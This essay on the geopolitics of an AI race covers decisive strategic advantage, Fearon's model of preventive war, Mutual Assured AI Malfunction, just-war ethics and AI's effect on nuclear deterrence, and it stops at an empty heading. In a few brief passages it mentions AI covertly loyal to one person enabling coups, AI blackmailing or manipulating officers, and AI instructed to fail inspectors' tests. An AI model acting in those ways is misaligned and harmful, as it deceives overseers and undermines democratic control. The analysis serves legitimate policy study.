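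Measurements available in 2026 suggest something closer to the slower case. METR has found that the length of task leading models can complete has doubled about every four months since 2024, so a developer with a six-month lead has AI that can handle tasks nearly three times as long as its rival's can. This is a valuable commercial advantage but far from world domination. The lead could grow if AI sped up only the leader's research. At twice the rival's pace, the leader would widen a gap of six months' progress to 18 months' within a year. But AI companies sell access to their models, so rival laboratories can get much of the same help.

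Nobody knows exactly how far ahead one country is of another in AI. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), writes that companies' decisions change the competitive balance within weeks or months, which would mean that leads have so far been easy to lose.

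Being first may also not be enough, because dominating a rival may take a large lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Supporters of racing seem to think that some level would let its owner dominate anyone even one level below.

Rivals have several ways to keep the gap small. They can copy what already works, while the leader may have to spend more and more to advance. They can also train their own models on the outputs of a better one (distillation) or steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of computer security whose top level would stop the best-equipped government hackers. In 2025 AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and they could not quickly reach level 4 or 5. Brundage mentions reports that hackers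 broke into OpenAI in 2023 and that a Chinese national stole trade secrets from Google.

Theft would help a rival less during an intelligence explosion. The thief would need enough chips and skilled staff to run and improve the stolen model, and a copy could be out of date within weeks. But Katzke and Futerman argue that better security is also dangerous, because rivals who cannot keep up by stealing the leader's research may decide to attack.

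A large lead might also be brief. If AI eventually levels off, as Ord expects, and both countries reach the same ceiling, the rival will get there only six months after the leader, so the leader would have to use its advantage quickly. But Ord leaves open whether every intelligence explosion would end at the same level, so the rival could also remain behind.

### Turning better AI into military power

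Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes two ways superintelligence could make a country dominant. It could produce a "wonder weapon" that disables an enemy's command systems and gets past its defences, or it could speed up science and industry so much that the country outgrows all others. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, over half thought it at least as likely as not that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

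The article quotes *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which compares a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs. The comparison leaves out that tens of thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic also helped the Spanish, and that the Aztecs had no way to destroy Spanish cities.

New technology has usually changed military power slowly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, thought it unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Armies need large numbers of weapons as well as clever designs, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. In another chapter of the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon similarly argues that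 if AI invented a superb swarm of drones, people would still have to build factories, change production lines and retrain military units. This would involve thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests, and greater intelligence cannot remove all those conflicts.

How fast a country can turn its lead into weapons therefore matters as much as the size of the lead. If a country is six months ahead but needs three years to build its new weapons, its rival may have similar designs before the first ones are built. Slow progress would also give rivals time to interfere, so Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be decisive only if it brought a sudden leap in military power.

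Hacking is the most plausible source of such a leap, because software does not have to be manufactured. Fearon concedes that a country could become much stronger in a conventional war if its AI found every weakness in the enemy's networks and fixed those in its own. He expects this advantage to be greatest in the short run, and does not know whether it is realistic.

### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect rivals

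Even overwhelming conventional strength would not give a country control of the world if its rivals could still destroy its cities, and Fearon argues that they probably could. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, the stronger side usually won wars between great powers. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

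The owner of a superintelligence could escape this only by destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons before launch or blocking every one afterwards. A disarming attack would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. As a hypothetical example, if the attack had 1,000 essential steps, each with an independent 99.9% chance of working, it would succeed only 37% of the time. Backups could improve those odds, but nobody could rehearse the real attack, so even a superintelligence would struggle to know how likely it was to work.

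A rival would also respond to growing danger. According to Fearon, it could:

- disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks and use codes printed on paper;
- add decoys, or missiles that change course unpredictably;
- move submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Baikal in Russia or Lake Qinghai in China, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters;
- smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country and hide them there.

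Fearon acknowledges that some of these measures would themselves be dangerous. They also take time, and a government might start too late, although its opponent would also need time to build new weapons.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be probable even if it is hard to conceive of. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare became a real danger. People who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

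This reply answers anyone who assumes that an unimaginable weapon is impossible, but Fearon's case also relies on limits that apply to any intelligence. If a general chooses between two plans by tossing a coin in private, a superintelligence cannot know the result before the toss. People who cannot judge what a superintelligence could do also have no good reason to be confident that it would defeat nuclear deterrents.

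Fearon's case is weakest on the people who control the weapons. He admits he does not know what a country could do against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail its leaders and officers. An AI could do harm without complete mind control, since a few well-placed officers could disable much of a small nuclear force.

Fearon's argument also doesn't apply to most countries. Only nine have nuclear weapons, and he accepts that AI could help a country seize territory from those that have none. A superintelligence might therefore let its owner dominate many countries while China, Russia or the United States remained independent. This would be a huge change in world politics but would fall short of the complete domination Bostrom describes. On present evidence, partial domination seems more likely, because complete domination would require a sudden leap in AI capability, a large lead over rivals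 and a way around nuclear weapons.

### What a winner might do

If a country gained complete domination, much would depend on who controlled that country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention the hope that a liberal democracy would leave other countries alone or help them become democracies. But even a well-meaning winner could do lasting damage by imposing the values it happened to hold at the time. If a government in 1800 had been able to fix its values forever, slavery might still be legal in much of the world. MacAskill uses the term "mistopia" for a future that is permanently worse than it could have been.

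An authoritarian winner might never lose power. Past tyrannies have ended when they lost wars, when soldiers refused to fire on crowds, or when the ruler died without a strong successor. A world government would have no foreign enemies, AI police would not change sides, and an AI system could keep enforcing a dead ruler's wishes. But no regime has lasted forever, and the claim that this one could is as speculative as the claim that it could conquer the world.

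Whether such a tyranny would be an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. Bostrom's includes it, even if the population kept growing, because most of what humanity could have achieved would be permanently lost. Cappelen and his co-authors would include it only if people could no longer make meaningful choices.

The winning country could also lose its freedom. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controlled the superintelligence could stage a coup. People who stage coups normally need soldiers and officials, who may refuse illegal orders. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study Fearon cites, warns that a head of state, military official or AI executive could instead use an AI workforce secretly loyal to one person.

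Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would preserve democracy only if it answered to democratic institutions and put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Designing such a system would require work in law and political philosophy as well as computer science, and a race would leave little time for it. They also doubt that any institution could effectively restrain so much power. In that case the best available outcome might be an enlightened despot, which is not what Americans who want to defend democracy against China are seeking.

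Nuclear weapons might protect China from an American superintelligence, but they would not protect Americans from it, because citizens have no comparable way to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman's warning about democracy could therefore be correct even if Fearon is right that no country could dominate all the others.

### Why belief in the advantage may be enough

Governments have to decide what to do before anyone knows whether superintelligence would be decisive, so their beliefs matter as much as the facts. Many influential people already expect a great deal from AI. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) state that AI will reshape the balance of power among nations. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, examines the premise that China would expect "near-total" disempowerment if only the United States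 had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would no longer be a great power.

If Fearon is right, the first country to build superintelligence could not disarm the others, so panic and a costly arms race are unnecessary. But an official who thought Fearon 90% likely to be right would still see a 10% chance that a rival's success would end the country's independence. That risk could be enough to justify joining a race or, as Brundage warns, striking first on incomplete information.

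Even a country that had no decisive advantage and did not want one would find it difficult to reassure such an official. The United States, for example, could not easily prove that its best AI was unable to find Chinese submarines. It would have to reveal secret systems to foreign inspectors, who might still suspect that Americans had told the AI to fail the inspectors' tests or had hidden a better AI.

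## Why a race could provoke a preventive war

A government that expects to lose a race to superintelligence could start a preventive war to stop its rival's project before it succeeds. But war would harm both sides, so they would seem to do better by making a deal. The best-known explanation of why they might fail to reach one comes from James Fearon, the political scientist who also doubts that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrents.

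### Why a deal usually beats a war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states in dispute over something they can divide, such as territory. Suppose all of it is worth 1, the two states are equally strong, and the winner of a war would take everything. Each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whether or not it won. Each has a 50% chance of winning, so war is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each. Any split that gives both sides between 0.4 and 0.6 is therefore better for both than fighting.

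More generally, if state A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*, both sides prefer peace whenever A's share is between

*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

With an 80% chance of winning and the same costs, A could expect to get between 0.7 and 0.9 of the territory without fighting.

This result requires that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their countries and that they can divide the prize or compensate each other for it. Although only one state can be first to build superintelligence, states could share access to it or the wealth it produced.

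To explain a war between rational governments, one must therefore explain why they missed a deal that both would have preferred. A conflict of interests is not enough to explain the war, and neither is the lack of a world government to prevent it. Fearon finds two main reasons why governments miss such deals. They may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal, or they may misjudge each other because both have reasons to hide the truth.

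### Promises that a stronger state would break

Now suppose one of the two states, the leader, is about to build superintelligence. The states are equally strong today, but the leader will soon have a 95% chance of winning a war against the laggard. The leader could then expect 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 from fighting, so it would refuse any smaller share, and the laggard would get at most 0.15.

The laggard could instead fight now, while the odds are even. If the future matters ten times as much as the present, war is worth 0.4 × 11 = 4.4 to the laggard. If it keeps the peace, the best it can hope for is to receive everything today and 0.15 later, which is worth

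1 + (10 × 0.15) = 2.5.

The laggard should therefore attack, even if the leader offers it the whole prize today.

These figures assume that war does lasting damage, making both the present and the future worse. In Fearon's own version, states bear the losses from war only once, which strengthens the case for war. Fighting is then worth (0.5 × 11) − 0.1 = 5.4, and peace is worth at most 1.6.

Yet war leaves both sides worse off than splitting the prize equally forever, which would give each 5.5 instead of 4.4. The leader would willingly promise such a split to avoid an attack. But once it had superintelligence, it would do better by demanding 0.85, and no court or police force could stop it. This is a commitment problem, in which a party that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength.

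In Fearon's account, the laggard may attack because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an invasion and the two governments understand each other perfectly. In 1914, for example, German and Austrian leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army. A stronger Russia might never have attacked them, but it could have pursued a bolder policy in the Balkans that threatened Austria-Hungary's stability. Even if Russia had promised restraint, nobody could have held it to the promise.

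The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so fear of Russia's growth probably made them more willing to risk a war that also had other causes.

Preventive war is rational only if the laggard expects a large shift of power. With the figures above, it would have to expect the leader's chance of winning to rise from 50% to more than 76%. Ordinary economic growth rarely changes the odds that much within a few years, but superintelligence is one of the few developments that people think could.

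### What superintelligence would add

Governments usually have some reason to keep their promises to weaker states, because other countries may stop trading with a state that breaks its word, or may join its enemies. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore such penalties. It is doubtful whether superintelligence would bring that advantage, but a state that was behind in the race and expected it to would have little reason to trust promises the leader made beforehand.

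Katzke and Futerman apply this reasoning to an American project. If China or Russia believed that the project would make their nuclear weapons useless, they would have to attack before it succeeded. They would also want to avoid a full nuclear war, so they might attack only data centres and chip factories, by hacking or with conventional weapons, and hope that the United States would limit its response too.

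Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if its nuclear-armed rivals did not understand what superintelligence would mean, did not know how far the project had got, or expected to win the race themselves. They consider each of these a poor basis for racing:

- Rivals who did not understand superintelligence would not be racing towards it, so the United States would have no need to hurry.
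- Rivals would probably notice so large a project.
- Rivals who expected to win would have to be close behind, which would leave the United States no time for extra safety work.

The list leaves out a fourth possibility, which is that rivals might understand the danger, know about the project and expect to lose, but hold back because they fear American retaliation. The argument therefore shows why a state that is behind in the race would have a motive to attack, but not that it would attack.

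War games provide a little evidence about what governments might do. Katzke and Futerman report that in one game about a race to superintelligence, players who fell behind regularly started direct military conflicts. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, describes milder results from two other exercises. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. Players do not risk their own cities, and the designers' assumptions about AI affect how they play, so war games are more useful for suggesting what could happen than for estimating how likely it is.

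The leader could also try to solve the commitment problem. In Fearon's model, a rising state can have good reason to limit its own growth or give away some of its new strength, because this may prevent an attack. European powers that made gains sometimes did this by letting their rivals take territory as compensation. With the figures above, the leader would only have to guarantee the laggard slightly more than 0.4, now and later, to make peace the better choice.

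The guarantee might be built into the superintelligence itself. IAPS discusses an American AI system designed to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor that lacks the same restriction. The United States might not want to limit itself in this way, and China would need to be able to verify that the restriction was real.

### Mistakes about who is stronger

War can also break out because the two sides disagree about who would win. If each state in the first example thought it had an 80% chance of victory, each would insist on at least 0.7 of the territory, and no division could satisfy both.

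Rational governments could compare their evidence, but they have reasons to bluff about their strength or conceal it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, and might have won concessions by convincing Russia of this. But Russia had no reason to believe mere claims about the quality of Japan's forces, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prepare.

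AI is likely to make such mistakes more common. A satellite can photograph a missile base or a data centre, but it cannot show which AI system the data centre runs or how good that system is at planning an attack. Rendall and colleagues add that one state might already have broken into the other's military networks without being detected. The intruder could not reveal this without losing its access, so its opponent might enter a crisis far too confident.

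Fearon suggested, however, that differences in how people interpret a complicated world might matter more than secret information. He knew of no clear case in which leaders took a rival's firmness in a crisis as a sign that its armed forces were stronger than they had thought. Two governments with the same facts about AI could easily disagree about its military value, since even experts who share their evidence disagree about it.

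Better information would make war less likely between two overconfident governments, but it could also provoke an attack by showing a lagging government that it was about to fall hopelessly behind.

### Taiwan

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its own. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would worsen tensions and make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

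Fearon's model helps explain why. Some disputes are over things that provide power, so a state that concedes one today is weaker in every later dispute. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. Finland refused, partly because it feared he would use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. According to Powell (2006), the same basic mechanism operates in such disputes and in preventive war.

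Control of Taiwan's chip factories could have a similar effect on an AI race. China might gain the factories or, if the fighting destroyed them, deprive the United States of their chips, so the United States would have more reason to defend the island. A war over Taiwan could also weaken the restraint that protects data centres elsewhere. IAPS suggests that Chinese attacks on AI facilities in the United States would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting.

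### Why governments might not attack

Nobody has built superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues think many leaders would dismiss it as science fiction. This disbelief could make governments careless about losing control of AI, but it would also remove the motive for a preventive war. IAPS notes that influential people in China seem more likely than influential Americans to doubt that today's approach to AI will produce superintelligence.

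In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine what makes preventive war more or less likely and apply the results to AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concludes from their paper that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This is awkward for people who warn about superintelligence, because leaders who hear how much AI could change the world may prepare for it better but may also become more willing to attack.

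According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about how large or how near the danger is might make the pressure on leaders to act especially strong, or it might discourage them from taking great risks.

An attack might also fail. Hackers may be unable to stop a large project, and a state that lost some data centres could rebuild them or move its work elsewhere. The laggard would then have started a war and still lost the race. In the example above, fighting now was worth 4.4 only because the winner of the war would control the prize permanently, so a raid that delayed the leader by a year would be worth much less.

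Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason for restraint. The United States and China both have them, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless.

In the model, nuclear weapons increase the losses from war. If each side lost 0.2 by fighting instead of 0.1, war now would be worth 0.3 × 11 = 3.3 to the laggard. Peace could be worth up to 3.5, because the leader would have more to lose from a later war and might settle for less. But this assumes that the laggard's weapons would still work once the leader had superintelligence. If the leader could then win without losses, the laggard could expect at most 0.05 later, and peace would be worth no more than 1.5. Nuclear deterrence therefore protects the leader best against rivals who expect their own deterrent to survive.

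Rendall and colleagues do not rule out an attack. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba, which would have changed the balance of power much less than a decisive strategic advantage would. They think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. As of late 2026, China did not appear to be racing and no government could be sure that superintelligence was near, so a deliberate preventive war between the United States and China seems unlikely. War would become more likely if progress suddenly accelerated, and leaders would have less time to find an alternative.

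### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments could use the threat of attack to create stability. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each superpower could destroy the other. Hendrycks and Khoja defend the idea against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

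Under MAIM, powerful states threaten to disable any rival AI project that seems likely to give its owner complete dominance or to escape human control. The main trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human help. The response would start small and escalate in steps, each giving the rival a chance to stop. A state might secretly corrupt a rival's training run, then launch an open cyberattack, then bomb a data centre, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI.

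This should deter a state because it would gain nothing from a project that its rivals would wreck before completion. If the United States and China could each wreck the other's projects, both would have reason to develop AI more slowly and to let the other see what they were doing. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect governments to make such threats in any case. They recommend making the threats safer by discussing in advance which projects would provoke an attack, allowing inspections, and not protecting data centres so heavily that rivals become alarmed.

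Despite its name, MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in that a state would act before its rival had finished building a superintelligence, rather than threaten to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The comparison makes MAIM look safer than it would be, because the United States and China could each answer an attack with nuclear weapons, which Iran could not.

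### Whether the threats would work

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that MAIM lacks most of the features that made nuclear deterrence effective:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | Gradual progress in AI, with no obvious threshold |
| Whether others can see it | Usually, since missiles are easy to detect | Perhaps not, since a rival may hide a project or its abilities |
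| Whether the attacker is known | Yes | Often uncertain |
| What the response achieves | Almost certain devastation | Perhaps only a delay |
| Whether both sides know the rules | Yes | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need all these features. Sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it. Vague thresholds can also deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies.

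A vague threshold works best when states can easily stay well away from it, but AI developers may not be able to. Abecassis points out that an AI system that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too. A company that only wanted to sell a better programming tool could therefore move closer to the threshold with every new version. A state that wanted superintelligence could also advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

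The two sides also disagree about how much warning there would be. Abecassis thinks an intelligence recursion might be too fast for rivals to notice and respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. Even with that much time, a rival would need to know what was happening inside the data centre. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it can detect only through those inspections. He prefers an earlier threshold that is easier to observe, such as the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres.

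Another dispute is over how much damage sabotage could do. Developers can return to a saved copy of their AI system if someone corrupts a training run. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian equipment for enriching uranium, probably damaged only 11% of the machines it could have reached. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres are expensive, hot and hard to put underground, and that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

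A made-up example shows how reliable the sabotage would have to be. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 10. If sabotage had a 90% chance of stopping the project for good, the state could expect a return of 10, which would only cover its costs. Sabotage therefore deters this state only if it works more than 90% of the time. If superintelligence were worth 1,000, sabotage would have to work more than 99% of the time. The belief that superintelligence would bring world domination therefore makes the threat of sabotage less likely to deter, although it also gives rivals a stronger motive to carry it out.

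Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a related problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue, in a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having rivals destroy it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats could still push a determined state towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection. They add that if the state ignored every warning, others would at least know what it intended. These effects would be useful, but they fall well short of preventing superintelligence, and revealing the state's intentions could be a step towards war.

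States that cannot rely on sabotage could threaten wider punishment, such as attacks on power stations or military bases. But Wildeford and Delaney argue that the threat of retaliation could deter these attacks too. In 2018 the United States declared that it might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders who knew this could treat a Chinese threat as a bluff.

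MAIM could also become more dangerous over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better surveillance and computer security may eventually make secret sabotage impossible, leaving states with only missiles to carry out their threats.

Oscar Delaney, one of MAIM's critics, later estimated its chances of working in an analysis for IAPS. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he saw a 60% chance that China would attack American AI projects seriously enough to delay them by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to a larger war. All the figures are one person's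 guesses, but they show that a government could think MAIM had a real chance of slowing AI and still find it too dangerous to rely on.

### Restraint and resilience as alternatives

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China rely on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's "Rideout" strategy, published in April 2026, also depends on resilience and draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

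These proposals conflict with MAIM on whether states should protect their AI industries. MAIM works only while data centres remain vulnerable, but a resilient industry gives a rival less to gain from attacking it. The danger that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe also applies here, since a rival that could no longer sabotage a project secretly might use missiles instead.

In Fearon's model, protecting the leader's data centres reduces what the laggard can gain by fighting now, but does not improve the share it can expect after the leader has superintelligence. Reassurance, or measures that help the laggard withstand the leader's AI, could improve that share. Protecting the data centres alone might therefore prevent an attack for a few years without removing the laggard's reason to attack.

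### Whether force could be justified

Even if a government could one day stop a dangerous project by force at an acceptable risk to itself, it would still have to ask whether doing so was right. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI. He wrote that countries in the agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted by MIRI). Under this proposal, unlike MAIM, the attackers would be enforcing a rule they also obeyed. But the country they bombed might never have accepted the rule, in which case they could not justify the attack by saying it had agreed.

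Philosophers in the just-war tradition ask, among other things, whether a state has a just cause for war, whether it has tried every reasonable alternative, and whether the harm it expects to do is proportionate to the harm it would prevent.

The usual just cause for war is defence against aggression. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), allowed a state to strike first only if the enemy clearly intended harm and was actively preparing it, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. He rejected wars fought merely to preserve the balance of power. By this standard, a rival's AI project would not normally be a just cause, because a state can train a powerful AI system for many peaceful purposes.

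Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description better fits the pursuit of total dominance through superintelligence, which others could regard as an act of war. Threatening sabotage would then be self-defence. But if the United States and China were both racing, this argument would give each a just cause to attack the other. It is more persuasive when the state claiming self-defence has stopped its own project or offered to.

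The danger of losing control of AI may provide a better cause for preventive war, because it does not depend on the rival's intentions. If a man stores explosives beside a school, other people may be entitled to remove them even if he means no harm. But they would need good evidence that he had explosives. A state would likewise need good evidence that its rival's AI was dangerous, and experts disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

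It is hard to judge whether war is a last resort when the danger grows gradually. A government could always negotiate for another month, but if it waited until the rival had superintelligence, an attack might no longer be possible. It could first try alternatives such as offering inspections or a joint pause. If it was also racing to build superintelligence, it could hardly claim to have exhausted the alternatives, because it had not tried stopping its own program.

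Proportionality is the hardest test to apply when one of the possible harms is extinction. Suppose that bombing a data centre would kill 1,000 people and have a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed 1 billion. The attack's expected death toll would be about 10 million. If the project had a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, an attack that eliminated this risk would prevent 80 million expected deaths and seem proportionate. An attack that only delayed the project and reduced the risk to 0.9% would prevent 8 million and seem disproportionate. Proportionality therefore depends on how much the attack would reduce the risk, as well as on how dangerous the project is.

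Even a tiny chance of extinction can outweigh killing many people in such a calculation. A one-in-a-million chance that 8 billion people die equals 8,000 expected deaths, which would seem to justify a raid that killed 1,000 people and carried no risk of escalation. If the 500 trillion possible future people in Sagan's estimate also count, a one-in-a-billion chance equals 500,000 expected deaths. Nobody could rule out such a small risk from many new technologies, so a government could find an excuse to bomb almost any advanced laboratory.

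One way to limit this is to count the extinction risk that the attack itself adds. If the attack had a 1% chance of causing a nuclear war, and such a war had a 1% chance of ending humanity, it would add a risk of one in 10,000. It would lower the overall risk of extinction only if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that. This rules out attacks that could start a nuclear war when the danger from AI is only one in a million, but it doesn't rule out attacks on countries too weak to retaliate.

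Another way is to judge a general rule allowing preventive attacks, rather than a single attack. In *Preventive War* (2004), the philosopher David Luban argued that a general right to preventive war would make wars far too common, because each rival would have grounds to attack the other and to fear being attacked. He made a narrow exception for threats from "rogue states" with a record of violence that were building weapons of mass destruction. A right to attack AI projects would face the same objection. The unilateralist's curse also applies, since any one of several governments could start a war by overestimating the danger, and the most frightened government would be the most likely to do so.

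Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a check on such mistakes in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). They would allow preventive force against grave threats to human rights, but a government would first have to present its evidence to an international body. Afterwards, an impartial inquiry would review the evidence, and the government would face penalties if it had been unsound. With superintelligence, the evidence would often come from spies whom the government could not expose, and the inquiry would come too late if the attack had started a nuclear war. The proposal would work best for a project still months or years from completion, when governments would also have the most time to settle the matter without force.

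## How AI could weaken nuclear deterrence

Fear of nuclear retaliation is the strongest reason for the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. AI could weaken that deterrent, and much of the danger would come from systems far less capable than a superintelligence.

### Why deterrence depends on a second strike

A state deters nuclear attack by being able to strike back. This second-strike capability is secure if enough of the state's weapons and command system would survive a surprise attack to do the attacker unbearable damage. States achieve this mainly by hiding weapons on submarines at sea or on trucks that keep moving. If two rivals both have this capability, neither gains by attacking first.

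Suppose a government counts any nuclear war as a loss of 100, whoever starts it. It has no reason to strike first, even if it strongly suspects that the enemy is about to attack. If AI made weapons on both sides easier to find, a government that struck first could destroy many enemy missiles before launch. Its loss would fall to 60, while the loss from being struck first would still be 100. It would do better to strike first if it thought an enemy attack more than 60% likely. If the loss from striking first were only 20, any suspicion above 20% would be enough. Each side also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which gives both more reason for suspicion.

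Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three ways AI could upset this balance, apart from provoking preventive wars over AI projects. Autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict or disable command systems, surveillance could find hidden weapons, and AI could influence or automate decisions to use nuclear weapons. More general AI could worsen all three by speeding up military research. A race would add to the danger by leaving rivals less time to negotiate limits. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so all three are mainly indirect risks of extinction.

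### Autonomous weapons

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that autonomous drones could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line. A government may have decided in advance how it would respond to an invasion or a nuclear strike, but not to a hundred small drone attacks. It might eventually threaten major military force to stop the attacks, and the conflict could then turn nuclear. Private groups might also get such drones, and a government could then blame the wrong enemy for an attack.

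Fast autonomous weapons could also attack command centres or the nuclear weapons themselves before a state could respond. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia on trucks and damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. People controlled that operation, but it showed that cheap drones can reach part of a large nuclear arsenal. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so such an attack does not automatically lead to nuclear escalation.

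A drone only needs AI that can navigate, recognise targets and coordinate with other drones, which falls far short of general intelligence. Reach is a harder problem, because small drones cannot follow a submarine across an ocean or break into a deep bunker. They therefore threaten bombers and exposed command posts much more than a whole arsenal. Hacking might reach targets that drones cannot, and a more capable AI could make a bigger difference there. But Rendall and colleagues note that AI could also improve computer security, and Fearon suggests the simpler precaution of disconnecting command systems from outside networks.

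### Finding hidden weapons

AI would have to pick out faint traces of submarines and mobile launchers in satellite images, radar signals and underwater sound recordings, then track them until an attack arrived. This is mostly pattern recognition, so a narrow system might do it. But no AI can find a submarine in data that contain no trace of it, so better sensors may matter as much as better software. A superintelligence might invent those sensors, or design a missile defence that stopped any missiles that survived the first attack.

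Suppose that a country has five submarines at sea and that its rival has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the rival has a 59% chance of destroying all five. An attacker would be reckless to accept a 41% chance that at least one submarine survives and fires at its cities. But a 59% chance of losing its deterrent would alarm the country that owns the submarines. Tracking technology that is too unreliable for an attacker to use could therefore still cause a crisis.

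Decoys and other countermeasures could lower the rival's chances of finding each submarine. But these chances may not be independent, because all five submarines might share a weakness, such as a distinctive engine noise. If AI discovered it, the rival might find them all.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, who pointed out in 2018 that AI could undermine deterrence merely by seeming able to find a country's missiles. A government that wrongly believed its rival could find its missiles might put them on high alert, ready to launch within minutes of a warning. It would then have to take ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. The rival would see the higher alert without knowing the reason, and might conclude that an attack was coming.

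A government's false belief that its deterrent is weak is harder to deal with than a real weakness. Decoys help against satellites, but they don't reassure a government that thinks its rival's AI can see through them. That government might build more weapons instead. According to *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), the United States, China and Russia are all trying to upgrade their arsenals because of gaps they perceive in their deterrents.

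### AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons

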